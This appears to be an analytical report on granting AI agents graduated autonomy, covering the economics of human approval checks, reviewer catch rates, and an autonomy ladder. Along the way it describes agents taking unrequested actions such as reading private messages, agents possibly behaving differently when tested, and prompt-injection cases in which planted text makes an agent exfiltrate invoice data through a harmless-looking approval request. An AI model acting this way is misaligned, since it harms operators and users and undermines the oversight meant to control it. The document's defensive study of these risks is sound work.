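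Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run calculations all day unattended. This is useful to operators because they can immediately change which actions an agent takes without approval, even though they can't make its model harder to fool as quickly.

A single autonomy level for a whole agent is too coarse. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. The purchasing agent can have separate autonomy levels for comparing prices, reordering from known suppliers and paying new ones.

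Some agents already get less autonomy on riskier tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code work unattended on his own code but approves each action when it reviews a colleague's code.

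Perhaps only a small share of actions need the stricter treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents, and a Claude model judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half the actions were software engineering, so an agent that mostly sends emails or payments would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

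### When a human check pays

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being a compromise, and a compromise would cost the operator an amount *L* that it couldn't recover. A reviewer stops a share *c* of bad actions, and each check costs *k*. Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the operator expects to lose (1 − *c*)*pL* and also pays *k*. The check therefore pays when

***p* × *L* × *c* > *k*, or *L* > *k* / (*pc*)**

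Attackers compromise 0.01% of the purchasing agent's orders. Assume that a reviewer catches 60% of bad orders and that each check costs $2 (about two and a half minutes of work for an employee paid $50 an hour). Checking every order then pays only if a compromise would cost more than $2 / (0.0001 × 0.6), or about $33,000, but the agent's cap is $500 per order. Checking all 20,000 monthly orders would cost $40,000, two-thirds of what the agent saves, and prevent about $600 of losses.

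Checks are worth much more where compromises are concentrated. If 2% of orders go to new payees and all compromises occur among them, each of those orders has a 0.5% chance of being compromised. Checking only those orders is worthwhile above about $670. If only half the compromises involve new payees, the threshold doubles to about $1,300, and the checks miss the other half.

Even the $670 threshold is above the $500 cap, so the company would spend $800 a month on 400 checks to save $600. Checks add little once a tight cap is in place, and the company could reasonably skip them and rely on the cap. Since a good check can justify a looser cap, the company could instead raise the cap for new payees to $2,000 and have someone approve anything above $670.

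The cost *k* of each check should include the savings lost when the reviewer wrongly refuses a good order. If reviewers refuse 14% of good orders, and each refusal loses the $3 that the agent would have saved, this adds about 42 cents to *k*.

The rule covers only average financial losses. A payment that could be too large for the company to survive losing needs a check or a ban, however unlikely a compromise is, and so does the disclosure of a medical file.

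### How well people check agents

The 60% catch rate has some support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day in about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 scripted actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The study involved no attacker, and some of the excessive actions were nearly harmless, such as a call to the airport that 88% of these participants allowed.

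How an approval request is presented to the reviewer also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval request that shows only the next step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

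In a test of four kinds of approval prompt, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of unsafe requests, taking a median of 16 seconds. With a screen that quoted the user's original restriction and stated where the file's contents came from, they approved 24% in 33 seconds. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5% in 39 seconds. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the facts at all, and the additional benefit of organising them could be due to chance. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the organised screen than with the ordinary prompt, 86% compared with 92%.

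Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which would make anyone suspicious, whereas a reviewer at the purchasing company would see one bad order in 10,000. The most realistic test of such rare dangers is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

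These testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works better than people do. But its usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. The purchasing company might therefore do better to give a manager one weekly list of proposed new payees than to interrupt someone for each one.

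The catch rate makes a large difference to when a $2 check pays:

| Share of bad actions caught | Checking every order pays above | Checking only new payees pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 76%, Hossain and colleagues' best screen | $26,000 | $530 |
| 60%, close to Yan's result | $33,000 | $670 |
| 13.6%, Anthropic's testers | $147,000 | $2,900 |
| 5%, Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | $400,000 | $8,000 |

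Weak reviewers can still be useful against an attack that hits many orders. If 20 reviewers each had an independent 13.6% chance of noticing the same fake supplier, the chance that at least one noticed would be about 95%. One person who sees all 20 orders is much less reliable, because someone who accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

An automated check is often more cost-effective. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If such a check cost one cent and worked as well on purchases, it would save more than it cost on any order above about $110. Human review added little in this experiment, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. But the commands weren't designed to fool the classifier, and an attacker who can fool the agent may find text that also fools the automated check.

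Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan let one group set rules in advance, such as never letting the assistant delete anything. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so software that treats them as evidence of trust could give an agent more freedom because its user was tired. It suggests having prompts show whether an action can be undone.

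Many people turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking.

Anthropic's February study offers a more favourable interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction but not necessarily safety. This argument is good for code, which people can test before releasing it, but weak for wire transfers, which may be complete before anyone can interrupt them.

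An operator can measure its catch rate by inserting harmless test requests that its reviewers should reject and counting how many they stop. The software must block any that they approve. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends such tests, along with choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. For example, a buyer waiting for a delivery is a bad choice to approve the supplier.

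### A rule for raising and lowering autonomy

The EU lets payment providers skip strong authentication on larger payments if their fraud rates are lower. An operator can likewise give an agent more authority if its compromise rate is lower.

Suppose the purchasing company will accept an expected loss of up to 10 cents per order, twice what it expects now. The highest compromise rate it can accept is then 10 cents divided by the cap. By the rule of three, the number of clean orders it needs is 3 divided by that rate, or 30 for every dollar of the cap.

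| Largest order without approval | Highest compromise rate | Clean orders needed | Time at 20,000 orders a month | Test attacks needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 days | 15 |
| $500 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 3 weeks | 75 |
| $5,000 | 0.002% | 150,000 | 7.5 months | 750 |
| $50,000 | 0.0002% | 1.5 million | More than 6 years | 7,500 |

The last column is much shorter because only one order in 200 meets an attack, and each test attack therefore provides as much evidence as 200 ordinary orders. This depends on an accurate exposure estimate, test attacks that resemble real ones, and a different scenario for each test. The company should require evidence from both test attacks and ordinary orders where it can.

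Requiring a perfect record can fail an agent that is safe enough. The purchasing agent's true compromise rate of 0.01% is half the limit for the $500 step, yet it has just a 22% chance of completing 15,000 orders without a compromise. The company could instead allow one compromise in 23,700 orders, or two in 31,500, with the same 95% confidence. It has to choose one of these three tests before the trial starts, because if it keeps extending the trial until the agent passes, the confidence falls below 95%.

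The rest of the rule could work like this:

1. **Each type of action has its own record.** Clean orders from known suppliers don't count towards permission to pay new ones. An order is clean only after someone has matched the payment to a delivery.
2. **A person authorises each increase.** Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, require both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision before an agent gains autonomy in a skill.
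3. **Software reduces autonomy automatically.** At the $500 step, five compromises in 30 days would move the agent down to $100. At $5,000, one would be enough.
4. **A change to the agent suspends its level.** A new model, tool or source of information moves it down one step until it passes the test attacks again.

The trigger of five would demote an agent that averages two compromises a month in about 5% of months. If the average rose to eight, it would demote the agent within the first month about 90% of the time. Five compromises would also use up the company's $2,500 loss budget, so one count can trigger both responses.

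Weber and Taneja measure competence by how often people correct the agent's work. Because a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking, they recommend planting occasional errors to check. Their formula promotes an agent only if its correction rate is lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never advance. A fixed limit on the correction rate, like the one in the table, avoids this problem.

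The suspension after a change matters because the agent's old record describes a different system. Feng and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's maximum autonomy that lapse when its tools or surroundings change. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, would demote an agent automatically if a model upgrade made its results worse. Hsu and colleagues apply the same idea to human reviewers. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, a bank can't claim that its agent works under human approval, even if its settings require it.

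A higher cap also raises what attackers can gain, so a record built on $500 orders is poor evidence of who will attack once the agent can pay $5,000. Before a larger increase, the company can let the agent propose larger orders that still need human approval, then audit what it would have bought. The company should also restart the count after every increase.

### Four agents

Applied to four hypothetical agents, the break-even rule and the ladder give very different answers.

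| Agent | What it may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public web pages and writes summaries | Everything | Nothing, unless someone will make a large decision from a summary |
| Buys supplies | Orders up to $500, within the shared daily limits | Larger orders from new payees, and changed bank details |
| Writes and deploys code | Writing, testing, and releasing to a few customers | Changes to permissions, secret keys, network access or stored data |
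| Wires money | Preparing transfers, and paying verified accounts within a low daily limit | Any new or changed account, and any transfer near the survival limit |

**The reading agent** can work at level 5 because it has no private data to leak and can't change anything. If compromised, it could still write a false summary, and planted text could pass through the summary to another agent. An operator who gave the agent customer records would have to cut off every route by which it could send them out.

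At 20,000 orders a month, the buying agent could build enough of a track record to reach the $5,000 step within a year, although the company might never need it to.

For the coding agent, making releases reversible can replace approval. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that planted text has corrupted a release, a review costs $25, and the reviewer catches 60% of bad releases. The review is worth its cost if a bad release would cost more than about $42,000. If a bad release to all customers would cost $100,000, the review is worthwhile. If the software goes to 5% of customers first and is withdrawn when something breaks, the loss might be $5,000. Protection against compromise then no longer justifies the review, though it may still be worth doing to find ordinary mistakes. A gradual release is much better at revealing crashes than hidden back doors, so a person should review changes that affect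 access or data. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

The wiring agent makes too few transfers to earn more autonomy through its record. At 100 a month, it would take 1,250 years to complete the 1.5 million clean transfers needed for the $50,000 step, so the operator has to rely on checks that don't depend on that record. Suppose a call to the payee on a known number costs $20 and catches 95% of false accounts. If 0.5% of transfers to new accounts are compromised, the call saves more than it costs, on average, for transfers above about $4,200. The operator could call about every new account, since there are only a few each month.

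### Three positions on how far to go

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit agents to low-risk tasks. They would tightly restrict every agent except the reading agent, and might rule out the wiring agent. They give three reasons to distrust any measured compromise rate: agents may behave differently when tested, small changes in wording can alter test results, and components that work properly alone can fail when they interact. The main strength of this position is that an operator who restricts agents to harmless tasks doesn't need to know the compromise rate.

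The weakness of this restriction is that it gives up the savings from work agents could do. The purchasing agent saves $60,000 a month and loses $1,000, and the employees who would replace it can also fall for fake invoices. The agencies don't intend the restriction to be permanent. They advise expanding access in stages, and the ladder is one way to do that.

The best case for giving agents more autonomy as models become robust comes from Anthropic. Its system card for Opus 5 reports that resistance to injection was the model's largest gain in agent safety. In the Trajectory Labs tests, no attack on Claude Code succeeded with auto mode on, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded with it off. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool succeeded 5.83% of the time with an automated reviewer and 19.03% without one. Delaying autonomy also has a downside. Anthropic reports that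 its staff's success rate on their hardest tasks with Claude Code doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3.

But those tests covered only 72 scenarios, so attackers might be able to break as many as about 4% of scenarios. The testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Johann Rehberger's successful attack on auto mode appeared within weeks. Falling rates justify higher caps on losses the operator can absorb, but they are weak evidence for permitting losses beyond that.

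Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that acts without any approval can be safer than one that calls for human help, if software blocks everything outside the agent's limits and the agent has a tested way to stop safely. The person on call may be slow, distracted or used to saying yes. Their example is card-fraud software that approves or declines a payment within milliseconds but can act only within fixed rules. For company-wide platforms on which staff build their own agents, they want the software to enforce a maximum level of autonomy for every agent.

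This position depends less on predicting attackers than the case for robust models does, and it allows more useful work than restricting agents to low-risk tasks. But some valuable jobs cannot be tightly bounded. An agent that answers customers' emails, for example, has to read private information and write free text to outsiders. Bounds can also fail, as the unenforced time limits in Bhardwaj and colleagues' software did.

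For losses that money can repair, bounded design is the best basis for autonomy, because the operator can test a cap far more easily than it can prove a very low compromise rate. Better models make losses within the cap rarer. Where harm is impossible to bound or repair, the agencies' advice is hard to improve on.

### Do safer agents simply get more authority?

If an operator gives an agent more power each time it becomes harder to fool, total losses may never fall. On the ladder, the purchasing company expects to lose $2,000 a month at the limit for each step, but the losses become rarer and larger as the cap rises, so the worst month gets much worse. The company would expect four losses a month with a $500 cap, one every two and a half months with a $5,000 cap, and one about every two years with a $50,000 cap.

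People are giving agents more authority. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans after it did better than manual approval in the company's tests, so in this case a measured improvement in safety led directly to more autonomy.

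The other figures are weaker evidence that safety was the cause. The longest stretches grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, and people may write permissive rules because they are tired of approval prompts. None of these figures measures losses, so they can't show whether total losses stayed level. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But people may use the two modes for different work, and a lower rate per session can still produce more total harm if agents do much more work.

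Raising the agent's cap can be reasonable even if losses stay level. If a higher cap lets the agent save the company $200,000 a month instead of $60,000, the same $2,000 of losses is a better deal for the company. It is no better for a supplier or customer who bears part of the loss and gets none of the saving.

An operator that wants losses to fall must raise an agent's authority by a smaller factor than the compromise rate improves, as the EU's table does for its largest card payments. The purchasing company could raise its cap by the square root of the improvement. If the compromise rate fell tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.002%, the cap would rise from $500 to about $1,600 instead of $5,000, and the expected loss per order would fall from 10 cents to about 3.
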